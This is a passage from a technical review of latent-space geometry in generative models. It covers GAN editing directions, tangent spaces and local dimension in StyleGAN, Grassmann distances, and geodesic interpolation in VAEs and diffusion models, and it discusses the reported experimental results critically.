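Representation autoencoders, a newer type of model, use features from a pretrained vision network as latent codes. *Information Is Not Implementation* (2026) perturbed such codes by equal amounts in different directions and measured the mean squared change in the decoded image. With features from DINOv2, the lowest-variance directions changed the image 51 times as much as the highest-variance ones. The ratio was 42 with SigLIP2 but only 0.43 with MAE. PCA ranks directions by variance, so with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 it would rank some of the most sensitive directions last.

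In GANs, the principal components separate large changes from small ones. In the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, the first 20 components contained all the large changes in layout and viewpoint. In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 held 85% of the variance and nearly all the visible detail. When the researchers fixed the first eight components of a cat's latent code and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

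A single component often mixes several attributes. The second component of the face model changed both head rotation and apparent gender, and applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that GANSpace's edits were high-quality but could be highly entangled. Independent component analysis, which estimates statistically independent factors instead of directions of largest variation, separated the attributes better.

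### The near-null space

Since the small eigenvalues belong to similar directions everywhere in the latent space, each GAN has a near-null space, made up of directions in which a code can move with little or no visible effect. No clear cutoff separates these directions from the ones that change the image. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) examined LowRankGAN, which splits JᵀJ into a low-rank part and a sparse remainder. The estimated rank kept falling as the regularisation grew stronger, and it levelled off only after the remainder exceeded half the size of the original matrix.

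The near-null space makes ordinary angles a poor way to compare editing directions. Suppose that u is a unit vector that turns a head, and that p and q are perpendicular vectors of length 3 in the near-null space. Then u + p and u + q turn the head in almost the same way, yet the angle between them is 84°. Conversely, p and p + u are only 18° apart, but the first leaves the image almost unchanged and the second turns the head. A better comparison is the angle between the image changes Ju and Jv, whose cosine is

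uᵀHv / √(uᵀHu · vᵀHv).

Wang and Ponce tested the idea on editing directions that another group had found in PGGAN by training a separate network. They removed every component outside the 60 leading eigenvectors, and the edits looked very similar to those made with the original directions. The removed components had made the vectors longer but had little effect on the image.

### Whether the leading directions are meaningful

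Wang and Ponce tested the directions on 185 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using images from four GANs. In each trial, participants saw five random images change along the same direction, which was one of the ten leading eigenvectors, one of the last ten, or a random direction perpendicular to the first 15. The steps along the leading eigenvectors were five to ten times shorter than those along the other directions. Participants who saw a change rated how similar it was across the five images and how hard it was to describe.

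| Direction | Change seen | Consistency (1–9) | Difficulty (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random, perpendicular to the first 15 | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Last | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

Short steps along the leading directions were easy to see, which is expected because LPIPS approximates human judgements of similarity. The consistency scores are more informative, since a large eigenvalue at one code does not guarantee that the same kind of change will appear at others. The leading directions' advantage over random ones was statistically significant but small, at 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. They were also no easier to describe than the random ones (P = 0.5), so an image can be sensitive to a direction that has no clear meaning.

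*Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) compared 600 GANSpace directions with 600 random ones in BigGAN. Annotators described in their own words how scenes changed along each direction. The paper measured their agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of texts. Annotators agreed less about the GANSpace directions (0.343) than about the random ones (0.375). The 600 GANSpace directions came from three layers and must include many lower-ranked ones, so the study did not test the leading components alone.

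A meaningful attribute can also have too small an effect to rank highly. Shen and Zhou report that SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in a PGGAN model of faces, because glasses are not a large variation. The direction they used instead raised a classifier's glasses score by 0.09 and its gender score by 0.55. A supervised method, which learns directions from labelled images, raised the glasses score by 0.24 but also changed the gender score by 0.37.

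In other kinds of model, the most sensitive directions may not correspond to recognisable edits. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, observe that large singular values in the decoders of latent diffusion models seem to be associated with fine detail such as edges and textures. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes a decoder so sensitive to directions leading off the data manifold that small steps along them produce visible artefacts.

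Still, the leading eigenvectors are a good place to look for edits. Wang and Ponce examined directions in BigGAN that another team had learned by a different method and then labelled. All but one of the interpretable directions had more than 95% of their squared length within the span of the ten leading eigenvectors, while the uninterpretable ones averaged about 10%. Some of this gap is inevitable because people can only label directions that visibly change the image.

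### Using the metric to search for images

GAN inversion means finding a code that reproduces a given image, usually by repeatedly adjusting the code to reduce the difference. Adam, a common optimiser, adapts its step size separately for each coordinate, which works poorly when the sensitive directions don't align with the coordinate axes. Wang and Ponce therefore averaged the metric over many codes and rotated the latent space so that its axes matched the averaged metric's eigenvectors.

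The rotation reduced the LPIPS distance between the target and the reconstruction in seven of eight comparisons, each with 200 to 300 images. For photographs from ImageNet, BigGAN's average error fell from 0.189 to 0.162. StyleGAN improved much less, for example from 0.344 to 0.334 on celebrity faces. For images that PGGAN had generated, its error rose from 0.027 to 0.045. The experiment compared the rotation only with unrotated coordinates, so it doesn't show whether SeFa's directions, which take much less computation to find, would have worked as well.

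The metric can also narrow a search done without gradients. Wang and Ponce looked for images that most strongly activate chosen units in an image classifier, using an evolutionary algorithm that tries many codes and keeps adjusting where it samples. In FC6GAN, they cut the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the highest activations. This fits the survey, in which 502 directions accounted for 99.9% of the eigenvalue total.

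They later used the method in experiments on macaque monkeys, where the firing of visual cortex neurons guided the search for images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) reports that limiting the search to about 500 dimensions made it more efficient without changing the outcome. They also used BigGAN's eigenvectors as test axes, adjusting the step lengths so that every axis changed the image by a similar amount. Neurons responded significantly to the changes along 445 of 1,088 axes. The experiment did not compare the eigenvectors with random axes, so it does not show whether the metric supplied better ones.

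## Tangent spaces and local dimension in StyleGAN

A latent direction can change the image strongly and still be a poor choice for editing, because it may lead to codes that the model never produces. This matters especially in StyleGAN, where the codes w from the mapping network f may occupy only a thin part of the space W. Adding a vector to w can then give the synthesis network a code it never received in training. The tangent space of the set f(Z) at w contains the directions in which w can move without leaving the set, at least for small steps.

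### Local Basis

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* introduced a method called Local Basis for finding these directions. It starts from a code z and its output w = f(z). The next step is to compute the Jacobian of f at z, a 512 × 512 matrix J_f that describes how w responds to small changes in z. The singular value decomposition of J_f gives pairs of unit vectors, uᵢ in Z and vᵢ in W, that satisfy

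J_f uᵢ = σᵢvᵢ,

with the largest singular value σ₁ first. A small step of length s along uᵢ therefore moves w by sσᵢ along vᵢ. The vectors v₁, v₂, … form the Local Basis at w, and the first k of them span a k-dimensional approximation of the tangent space. To edit an image, the user adds a multiple of one of the leading vectors to w and runs the synthesis network.

The calculation involves no images, so it ranks directions by how far a change in z can move w along them. It takes about 0.05 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An earlier method, which decomposed the Jacobian of the whole generator, took hours to find a direction for one image.

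Local Basis gives the same directions as applying PCA to the nearby codes w produced by small Gaussian changes to z. GANSpace instead applies PCA to codes from all over W. *GeoEdit* (2026) uses the local version for diffusion models, applying PCA to the outputs from slightly different starting noise.

If f is piecewise linear, as a network with leaky ReLU activations is, a straight edit along vᵢ stays exactly within f(Z) until the corresponding z crosses into another linear region. Longer edits can leave f(Z). The same paper therefore proposes Iterative Curve-Traversal, which divides the edit into short steps, recomputes the Local Basis after each one, and continues along the vector closest to the previous direction. Each step moves z within Z, so every code w along the curve is an output of f.

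### Local and global edits compared

The researchers compared image quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and records the features from one of its layers. If the features have means m_r and m_g and covariances C_r and C_g, then

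FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½).

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower values are better. FID describes a whole set of images, so it cannot show whether an individual edit had the intended effect.

The test used StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs. For each method and edit length, the researchers generated 10,000 edited images along the first direction and another 10,000 along the second. GANSpace and SeFa, which use the same directions for every image, gave relatively low FID for short edits. Their FID rose sharply with longer edits, and at a length of 12 in W the faces had visibly degraded. Local Basis gave much lower FID for long edits, with or without the curved path.

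The researchers attribute the failures to global directions leaving f(Z). This is plausible, but steps of equal length in W do not necessarily change the image by the same amount, and an edit that leaves the image unchanged also keeps FID low. *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of Local Basis edits that had little effect. In one, a direction chosen to turn cars from a side view to a front view left the images unchanged.

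Staying within f(Z) also doesn't guarantee that an edit keeps its meaning. In another experiment, the researchers took a direction for "old" from StyleCLIP, which finds edits from text descriptions. Moving in a straight line along it added wrinkles and soon ruined the image. A curved path that used the direction only at the start preserved image quality but did not reliably age the face. Ageing worked better when each step followed the Local Basis vector closest to the StyleCLIP direction.

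### Distance between tangent spaces

Global directions can work everywhere only if tangent spaces at different codes share directions. Principal angles measure how much two subspaces of the same dimension differ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the pairs already chosen, which gives k angles for two k-dimensional subspaces.

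As *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (2014) notes, standard matrix decompositions give these angles directly. If the columns of M and M′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of MᵀM′ are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θ_k. The Grassmann distance combines the angles:

d = √(θ₁² + … + θ_k²).

The Grassmann geodesic distance between two k-dimensional tangent spaces is at most √k · π/2, according to *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (2025), so it tends to grow with the number of dimensions. Dividing it by √k gives a normalised distance between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57).

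Take two planes in ordinary space that share a line and tilt away from each other by 30°. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the first plane, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, cos 30°, sin 30°) span the second. Then

MᵀM′ = diag(1, 0.866),

so the principal angles are 0 and 30°, or 0 and 0.524 radians. The Grassmann distance is 0.524, and the normalised distance is 0.524/√2 ≈ 0.37.

Another common measure, the projection distance, is the sine of the largest principal angle, which is 0.5 here. It ignores how many directions the subspaces share. Suppose two 50-dimensional subspaces share 49 directions, and the one remaining direction in each is perpendicular to the other. Their projection distance is 1, the same as if all 50 directions were perpendicular. The normalised Grassmann distance is 0.22 in the first case and 1.57 in the second.

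### Why W is "warped"

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* used both distances to compare tangent spaces in the StyleGAN2 face model. It measured 1,000 pairs at random codes, 1,000 pairs at close codes (0.1 apart in z), and, for reference, 100 pairs of random subspaces. Tangent spaces at random codes differed much more than those at close codes, but less than random subspaces did. The paper concludes that W is "globally warped", with only limited alignment between distant codes.

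A typical tangent space was closer to the leading GANSpace directions than to the tangent space at another random code, so these directions capture some of what the tangent spaces share. But tangent spaces at codes whose z differed by 0.5 were much closer to each other than to the GANSpace directions.

"Warped" here means that the tangent space turns as the code moves. This also happens on a rolled sheet of paper, even though the paper has no intrinsic curvature. Some of the measured turning may come from the choice of k, because the chosen subspace can change abruptly where the kth and (k + 1)th singular values are nearly equal.

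### Why W can also be "homogeneous"

Wang and Ponce found that GAN latent spaces are fairly homogeneous, with log-scale similarities close to 0.9 in W. This is compatible with the finding that W is warped, because the two results describe different maps. Local Basis describes the map f from Z to W, which determines where the codes w lie. Wang and Ponce's metric in W describes the map from W to the image, and so measures how the image responds to a step in any of W's 512 directions, including those that f barely uses. If image features responded linearly to w, this metric would be the same everywhere, however much f(Z) bent within W.

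The statistics also differ. Suppose four fixed latent directions have eigenvalues of 100, 50, 0.001 and 0.0001 at one code, and the first two values are swapped at another. Wang and Ponce's log-scale similarity is 0.997, because each direction's effect keeps roughly the same order of magnitude. The linear-scale similarity is 0.64, which partly reflects the swap. But the leading directions at the two codes are perpendicular, so the distance between the one-dimensional leading subspaces is as large as possible. The distance between the two-dimensional leading subspaces is zero.

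A fixed direction can therefore have a similar effect on many images, but a long step along it leaves the set of codes that f produces. This would explain why global edits that work well over short steps fail over long ones.

### Estimating the local dimension

Comparing tangent spaces requires a choice of k, and the singular values of the mapping network offer no obvious cutoff. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* chooses k separately at each code with a statistical test. It models the Jacobian as a low-rank matrix L plus Gaussian noise:

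J_f = L + σN,

where the entries of N are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A trained network's Jacobian contains no random noise of this kind, so the model serves only as a way to separate large variations from small ones.

On average, noise raises every eigenvalue of J_fᵀJ_f by the same amount, so an eigenvalue counts as signal only if it is larger than noise alone would make it. The Tracy–Widom distribution, a result from random matrix theory, describes how large the top eigenvalue of pure noise is likely to be. The test goes through the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. At the kth step, it treats all smaller eigenvalues as noise, estimates the noise level from them, and checks whether the kth eigenvalue exceeds the limit for noise. If it doesn't, the test stops and gives a dimension of k − 1.

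The smallest singular values are about a billionth of the largest, far below what the assumed Gaussian noise would produce. They make the estimated noise level too low, so the test accepts more than 200 directions. To avoid this, the researchers first discard every eigenvalue at or below a fraction θ of the largest one. They tried values of θ from 0.0005 to 0.01, which correspond to cutoffs of about 2% to 10% of the largest singular value.

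The estimated dimension depends strongly on the threshold θ. In W, the 150th singular value is only about 0.5% of the largest, so every threshold removes it before the test begins. At one code, the strictest threshold gave a dimension of 44, and looser ones generally give higher estimates. The order of the layers is more reliable, because the estimated dimension fell with each layer of the mapping network at every threshold. Estimates for the first layer were unstable at low thresholds, so the main analysis covers layers 3 to 8.

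A Jacobian describes only very small changes, so the researchers also tested larger ones. They moved w a distance of 2 along vₖ, then ran 1,000 optimisation steps to find a z whose output f(z) was as close as possible to the new point. The remaining error should be small if f(Z) extends far enough in that direction. As k increased, the error grew slowly at first, then sharply. The estimated dimensions did not exceed the value of k at this transition, and the estimate with θ = 0.005 came closest to it.

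Some of this pattern follows from the definition of a singular value. To a first approximation, reaching the new point requires moving z by 2/σₖ, which is large when σₖ is small. A second check is more informative because it uses images, which played no part in the estimate. Edits along directions near the estimated dimension changed the image much less than edits along the first two. At the code with dimension 44, edits along the first 44 directions changed gender, skin colour, age and other features, while edits along much later directions had only minor effects. The researchers treat the estimate as an upper bound on the number of meaningful edits, since some directions within it may have no clear meaning.

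### Distortion

The same paper combines the dimension estimate and the normalised distance into a score called Distortion:

Distortion = (average distance between tangent spaces at random codes) / (average distance at close codes).

Codes again count as close if their z differ by 0.1. When two codes have different estimated dimensions, the calculation uses the smaller one for both. A low score means that tangent spaces at distant codes are almost as similar as those at neighbouring ones. If the same directions controlled the image's attributes everywhere, all tangent spaces would contain them, and the score should be low. However, it could also be low because neighbouring tangent spaces differ from each other.

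To test whether Distortion predicts how well global edits work, the researchers treated each layer of the mapping network as a latent space. They edited 50,000 images along the first GANSpace direction and 50,000 along the first Local Basis direction. The FID gap, the difference in FID between the two sets, measures how much image quality the global direction loses. Distortion correlated with this gap at 0.98 for a StyleGAN2 model of cats, and at 0.81 and 0.70 for two versions trained on faces. Choi and colleagues later reported 0.73 instead of 0.81 for the same face model.

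These correlations are limited evidence because each model has only six points, one for each layer from 3 to 8. With six independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the cat model's clearly does. The layers also follow one another in a single network, so anything that changes steadily with depth could produce a similar correlation.

For the standard face model, layer 7 had the lowest Distortion score, whereas a simpler rule would be to use the last layer, layer 8, which is W itself. When the researchers combined edits along the first two GANSpace directions, layers 3 and 8 produced visible artefacts, but layer 7 did not. This suggests that Distortion can pick a better layer than the simpler rule, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

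### Disentanglement and the choice of basis

A latent space is disentangled if each axis controls one attribute, such as age or hair colour. The DCI score (for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures this by testing, on labelled images, how well the latent coordinates predict the attributes and whether each coordinate matters mainly for one of them. The researchers labelled 10,000 generated faces with 40 attribute classifiers and computed DCI for each layer. Lower Distortion went with higher DCI in StyleGAN and in one version of StyleGAN2, where the correlation was −0.91. In the standard version of StyleGAN2 the relationship was only moderate, and layers with low Distortion had widely varying DCI scores.

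DCI can change while Distortion stays the same because one tangent space has many bases. Suppose the axes of a tangent plane are two perpendicular directions, one that changes age and one that changes a smile. Rotating both axes by 45° within the plane leaves the plane unchanged, so Distortion stays the same. But each axis now changes both attributes, so DCI falls.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by improving existing bases without changing the subspaces they span. Their method, the Fréchet basis, first averages the local tangent spaces at 1,000 latent codes by finding their Fréchet mean, the subspace with the smallest total squared Grassmann distance to them. It then chooses axes within that subspace by averaging the Local Basis vectors from the same codes. The second step also works on the subspaces from GANSpace and SeFa. The table gives the results in W for StyleGAN2 faces, with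 edits of length 2.

| Global basis | FID (lower is better) | DCI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa, new axes in the same subspace | 7.89 | 0.337 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace, new axes in the same subspace | 8.63 | 0.336 |
| Fréchet basis | 7.49 | 0.350 |

Most of the improvement in DCI comes from the new axes, and the averaged subspace adds a little more. The Fréchet basis had a higher DCI than GANSpace in 17 of 18 cases, which covered six layers in each of three face models.

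The Fréchet basis also did better than Local Basis within small neighbourhoods, where local directions should have the advantage. Choi and colleagues computed DCI within small neighbourhoods of 100 codes and averaged the scores. In W of StyleGAN2, the Fréchet basis scored 0.740 and Local Basis 0.665. The Fréchet basis also scored higher in the other two models. The local tangent space may show where a code can safely move, but its singular vectors are not necessarily the best axes for separating attributes.

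### Keeping long edits within bounds

Some applications, such as using an optimiser to find an image that matches a text description, need large moves in many directions. In *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images*, Harada, Aihara and Sakai (2023) use the singular values to limit each step. They write the desired change in w as a combination of Local Basis vectors and restrict the coefficient of vᵢ to between −ασᵢ and ασᵢ. They convert the result into a change in z and apply f to the updated z to get the new w. With α = 1, which they recommend, z moves by at most 1 along each uᵢ per step.

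For 1,000 random pairs of a starting code and a target direction, they took 500 steps and measured FID. In a StyleGAN2 model of landscapes, images became less realistic with straight and random moves through W, but stayed realistic with bounded steps and Iterative Curve-Traversal. Bounded steps also travelled further towards the target than Iterative Curve-Traversal, especially early on. Results were similar for five other combinations of model and dataset. The comparison did not include small, fixed-length steps taken directly in Z, which would also keep every w within the outputs of f, so it doesn't show how much the singular values contributed.

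The method needs the original z, but some techniques for finding a real photograph's code return only an extended version of w. It also cannot repair images that the model renders badly from ordinary codes. Harada and colleagues observed some unrealistic images even with bounded steps.

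## Shortest paths and interpolation

A straight line between two latent codes is the simplest way to turn one generated image into another, but the image may change quickly along one part of the line and hardly at all along another. A geodesic is a locally shortest path under the pullback metric, so no small adjustment to it can reduce the total change in the output. Moving along a geodesic at constant speed changes the output evenly. The geodesic's length also gives a distance between codes that clustering algorithms can use instead of straight-line latent distance. In counterfactual explanation, the path ends at the code for the altered image.

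The trough G(a, b) = (a, b, a²) shows how straight latent paths differ from geodesics. The straight latent path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 1.798 on the trough and reaches its latent midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), after 42% of that length. The geodesic, which becomes a straight line when the trough is unrolled, has length 1.785 and its midpoint is at about (0.61, 0.5). So a straight latent path need not be a geodesic even on a surface with no intrinsic curvature, and the two paths can have noticeably different midpoints even when their lengths differ by less than 1%.

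### Finding a geodesic

Length is awkward to minimise directly because a path can speed up and slow down without changing its length. Most methods minimise the energy instead:

E = ½ ∫₀¹ γ̇ᵀJᵀJγ̇ dt.

The energy is at least L²/2, and equals L²/2 only when the output changes at constant speed. Minimising the energy therefore both shortens the path and evens out the speed. On the trough, the straight path has an energy of 1.67 and the geodesic has an energy of 1.59.

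Shao and colleagues replace the continuous path with a series of codes z₀, …, z_T. They keep the two end codes fixed, start with the others on a straight line, and adjust them to minimise

E ≈ (T/2) Σ ‖G(zᵢ₊₁) − G(zᵢ)‖².

The gradient with respect to an intermediate code is

−T J(zᵢ)ᵀ [G(zᵢ₊₁) − 2G(zᵢ) + G(zᵢ₋₁)].

The expression in brackets points from the current output towards the midpoint of its two neighbours. Gradient descent moves the output in that direction, and multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of the movement that would leave the surface. For models with an encoder, Shao and colleagues save time by using the encoder's Jacobian in place of Jᵀ, but the steps then no longer follow the exact gradient.

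Other methods represent the path as a smooth curve. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) uses a small neural network that maps t to a latent code. In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) use a cubic spline and add a control point whenever the length stops falling. They also tried solving the differential equation that geodesics satisfy, but this requires second derivatives of the generator and did not consistently give shorter paths than direct minimisation.

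All these methods can stop at a path that is shorter than the straight line but not the shortest. A series of codes has another weakness, because its energy depends only on the outputs at those codes. With few codes, the generator's output may take a long detour between two neighbours without changing the energy. Shao and colleagues used ten points for each path between images.

### Why the shortest path can leave the data

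In regions of latent space without training data, a generator's outputs depend on how the network extrapolates. If the outputs change little across such a region, the shortest path may run through it. Hauberg demonstrates the problem in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* with 200 points on a closed loop, embedded in 1,000 dimensions with some noise. The points' two-dimensional latent codes form a ring, so a geodesic between them should follow the ring.

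Hauberg first fits deterministic models to these codes. One model gives a constant output far from the data. Its metric falls to zero there, so a path can leave the ring, travel any distance without adding to its length and return somewhere else. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". Another model extrapolates linearly, which makes the surface flat across the hole, and its geodesics cut almost straight across, as do those of an ordinary autoencoder.

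More data on the ring would not solve this, even without noise. Standard training favours smooth functions, whose derivatives stay small where no data constrain them. Geodesics would stay on the ring only if the metric were large everywhere else, but a generator with such steep derivatives away from its data would be unstable. Hauberg concludes that a deterministic model cannot reveal the hole.

A model that estimates its own uncertainty can keep shortest paths close to the data. Hauberg uses a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over possible generators instead of a single one. Averaging the metric over this distribution adds a term that is close to zero near the data and grows with distance from them. The resulting geodesics approximately followed the ring of data. Hauberg compares the role of uncertainty to that of topology, which describes the holes and boundaries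 of a surface. The method still needs dense data on the manifold, because a sparsely sampled stretch would look like a hole.

### Adding decoder uncertainty

Arvanitidis and colleagues apply the same idea to VAEs whose decoders output a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel:

x = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a fixed ε, the Jacobian is J_μ + diag(ε)J_σ. When JᵀJ is averaged over ε, the cross terms vanish because ε has mean zero, and the squared entries of ε average to one. The expected metric is therefore

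E[JᵀJ] = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

A VAE normally draws new noise for each output, so its samples do not form a smooth surface, and Hauberg questions whether a pullback metric strictly applies to them. But the expected metric is also the ordinary pullback metric of the map from z to (μ(z), σ(z)), which is smooth if both networks are.

In this second description, σ can be pictured as a height. A path into an uncertain region has to climb and later come down, which makes it longer. The extra term depends on the slope of σ and not its value, so crossing a plateau of constant high uncertainty adds nothing. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore describe a "wall" around the data. There is no wall if σ is the same everywhere, a setting they found to be common in publicly available VAE code.

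An ordinary network for σ doesn't reliably produce a wall either, because it is fitted only where there are data and extrapolates arbitrarily elsewhere. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore model 1/σ² as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on clusters of encoded training data. Away from the bumps, 1/σ² falls towards a small constant, so σ rises. The shape of the wall depends partly on a setting the user chooses, which controls the width of the bumps and thus how quickly the metric changes.

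Hauberg tested both versions on the ring. The table gives the correlation between the lengths of the estimated and true geodesics, and the average Hausdorff distance between the two paths. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

| Model | Correlation of lengths | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.975 | 2.83 |
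| VAE, ordinary network for σ | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE, Gaussian bumps for 1/σ² | 0.983 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |

The ordinary σ network did no better than the autoencoder, while the bumps brought the paths much closer to the ring. The correlations barely reflect this difference, because points that are farther apart along the ring are also farther apart across the hole. Accurate relative lengths are therefore weak evidence that a path takes the right route.

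*Pulling back information geometry* extends the approach to decoders with other output distributions. It measures a path's energy by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of difference) between the output distributions at successive points. In VAEs trained on handwritten 1s, paths under both this metric and the earlier one followed the data well only when the researchers forced the decoder to be uncertain away from its training codes. With yes-or-no outputs, some paths failed to converge. The researchers suspect their penalty was too weak, because probabilities near one half are already highly uncertain.

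They acknowledge that the method works well only if the decoder's uncertainty is well calibrated, which here means high wherever training data are scarce. They know of no principled way to ensure this, though heuristics exist. With the Gaussian bumps, the paths follow the data largely because the positions of the training codes determine where the walls are. A simpler method that uses much of the same information is to link nearby training codes into a graph and find the shortest route through it.

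### Clustering with geodesic distances

The best evidence that the expected metric is useful comes from clustering. Arvanitidis and colleagues trained a VAE on each of three sets of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images per digit, and grouped the codes with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k cluster centres. They compared the clusters with the true digits using the F-measure, where 100% is a perfect match.

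| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

This is a real test of the distances because the metric did not use the digit labels. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty term, or whether a clustering method based on gaps between dense regions would have done as well with straight-line distances. *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) later presented a geodesic algorithm designed to run in standard deep-learning software.

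Arvanitidis and colleagues also found that images changed more smoothly along geodesics than along straight lines, and that random walks under the expected metric stayed near the data for longer. These results are less informative because a geodesic at constant speed changes the decoder's output evenly by definition, and the wall exists to keep paths near the data.

### How close straight lines come to geodesics

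Computing geodesics brings little benefit if straight latent lines are already close to them. Shao and colleagues first trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on points from a saddle-shaped surface. Between two distant points, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the path traced by a straight latent line.

The difference was much smaller for VAEs with 32 latent dimensions trained on photographs. The datasets were CelebA, a set of celebrity faces reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and SVHN, which contains 32 × 32 pictures of house numbers. Geodesics were still shorter, but the two methods gave similar intermediate images. They also gave similar results when averaging groups of faces and when transferring edits from one face to another.

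Shao and colleagues looked for curvature more directly by applying multidimensional scaling to the geodesic distances between 400 faces. This method produces negative eigenvalues if no arrangement of points in flat space could have those distances. Some eigenvalues were negative but very small compared with the positive ones, so Shao and colleagues concluded that the learned manifolds had little curvature.

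They also tested whether either distance placed images with the same label closer together, using the score

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances within groups) / (sum of squared distances over all pairs).

The faces formed four groups of 100, defined by hair colour and whether the mouth was open. The house numbers formed ten groups of 50, one for each digit. The last column below shows the expected score if the labels were assigned at random, which follows from the share of pairs with the same label.

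| Images | Geodesic distance | Straight-line distance | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.7782 | 0.7639 | 0.7519 |
| House numbers | 0.9025 | 0.9021 | 0.9018 |

For house numbers, both distances scored almost the same as random labels. Neither grouped the digits, so we can learn little from these scores about which distance is better. For faces, both did slightly better than chance, but the geodesic's margin was about twice as large (0.026 against 0.012). We therefore can't conclude from the similar scores that the two distances are interchangeable.

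Hauberg argues that the apparent flatness is probably an artefact, because Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's mean. A smooth mean can bridge gaps in the data almost linearly, as the ring example shows. The explanation is plausible, but Hauberg did not test it on the face or house-number models. Shao and colleagues had cautioned that their results covered only one type of network and two image datasets.

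Michelis and Becker included the uncertainty term and found a larger difference. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on the handwritten digits 2, 4, 5 and 7. They took a step from each of 1,000 random codes along the leading eigenvector of the metric, then searched for a path between the start and end codes that was shorter than the straight line. The search shortened the path by 10.2% on average, which they consider large enough to matter.

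Michelis and Becker describe this as a worst-case figure because the leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest change. But a straight line in a direction that changes the image quickly isn't necessarily much longer than the shortest path, so the lines between other pairs of codes could be shortened more. The search may also have missed shorter paths. The reduction in length varied widely across the latent space, and differed between two VAEs even for the same pairs of images. They conclude that a few chosen interpolations are a poor basis for comparing models. They measured only length, however, so their result does not show that the shorter paths produce better images.

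Neither experiment provides much evidence about large generators. Wang and Ponce note that several early geodesic methods used shallow VAEs and small images. Michelis and Becker found that the leading direction varied across their two-dimensional latent space, whereas Wang and Ponce found it more consistent in GANs.

### Paths through likely regions

Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models*, keep paths near the data by penalising improbable points directly. If p is the probability density learned by the model, the simplest version of their method minimises

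½ ∫₀¹ ‖γ̇‖² dt − λ ∫₀¹ log p(γ(t)) dt.

The first term favours short, even paths, and the second favours likely regions. The method needs the density, or at least the gradient of its logarithm, which a diffusion model learns as its score function. It does not need an estimate of the decoder's uncertainty.

The penalty depends on how long the path spends in each region, so the best path moves quickly through unlikely regions. When the data form two separate clusters, a large λ makes the path jump across the gap. This raises the average likelihood of the points along the path, partly because fewer of them fall in the gap. Rygaard and colleagues found that very high values of λ caused sudden jumps, and they chose a compromise between likelihood and smoothness.

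In tests with four small models on synthetic data, their paths were more likely than those of every competing method that produced a result. They acknowledge that this is expected because the method optimises likelihood. Image quality is a more independent test. They trained a model of animal faces that assigns a likelihood to each compressed image, and compared their paths with geodesics under seven metrics, most of them built from the learned density. Their method gave an FID of about 150 (lower is better), against 180 to 198 for the others. The comparison did not include straight lines.

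A second experiment did, using a large text-to-image diffusion model to interpolate between animal faces. It also measured the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares image features differently from FID. Lower values are better for both.

| Path | FID | KID (± 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based, in data space | 172.7 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood-based, in noise space | 182.7 | 0.12 |
| Straight line | 200.6 | 0.08 |
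| Circular arc | 184.2 | 0.12 |
| NoiseDiffusion, a method made for diffusion models | 174.5 | 0.11 |

The straight line had the worst FID but the best KID, and the KID differences are small compared with their uncertainty. Rygaard and colleagues report no major difference in realism between the methods. Their paths in data space sometimes gave blurry images, so they converted these paths to noise and back, and the first row therefore reflects both steps.

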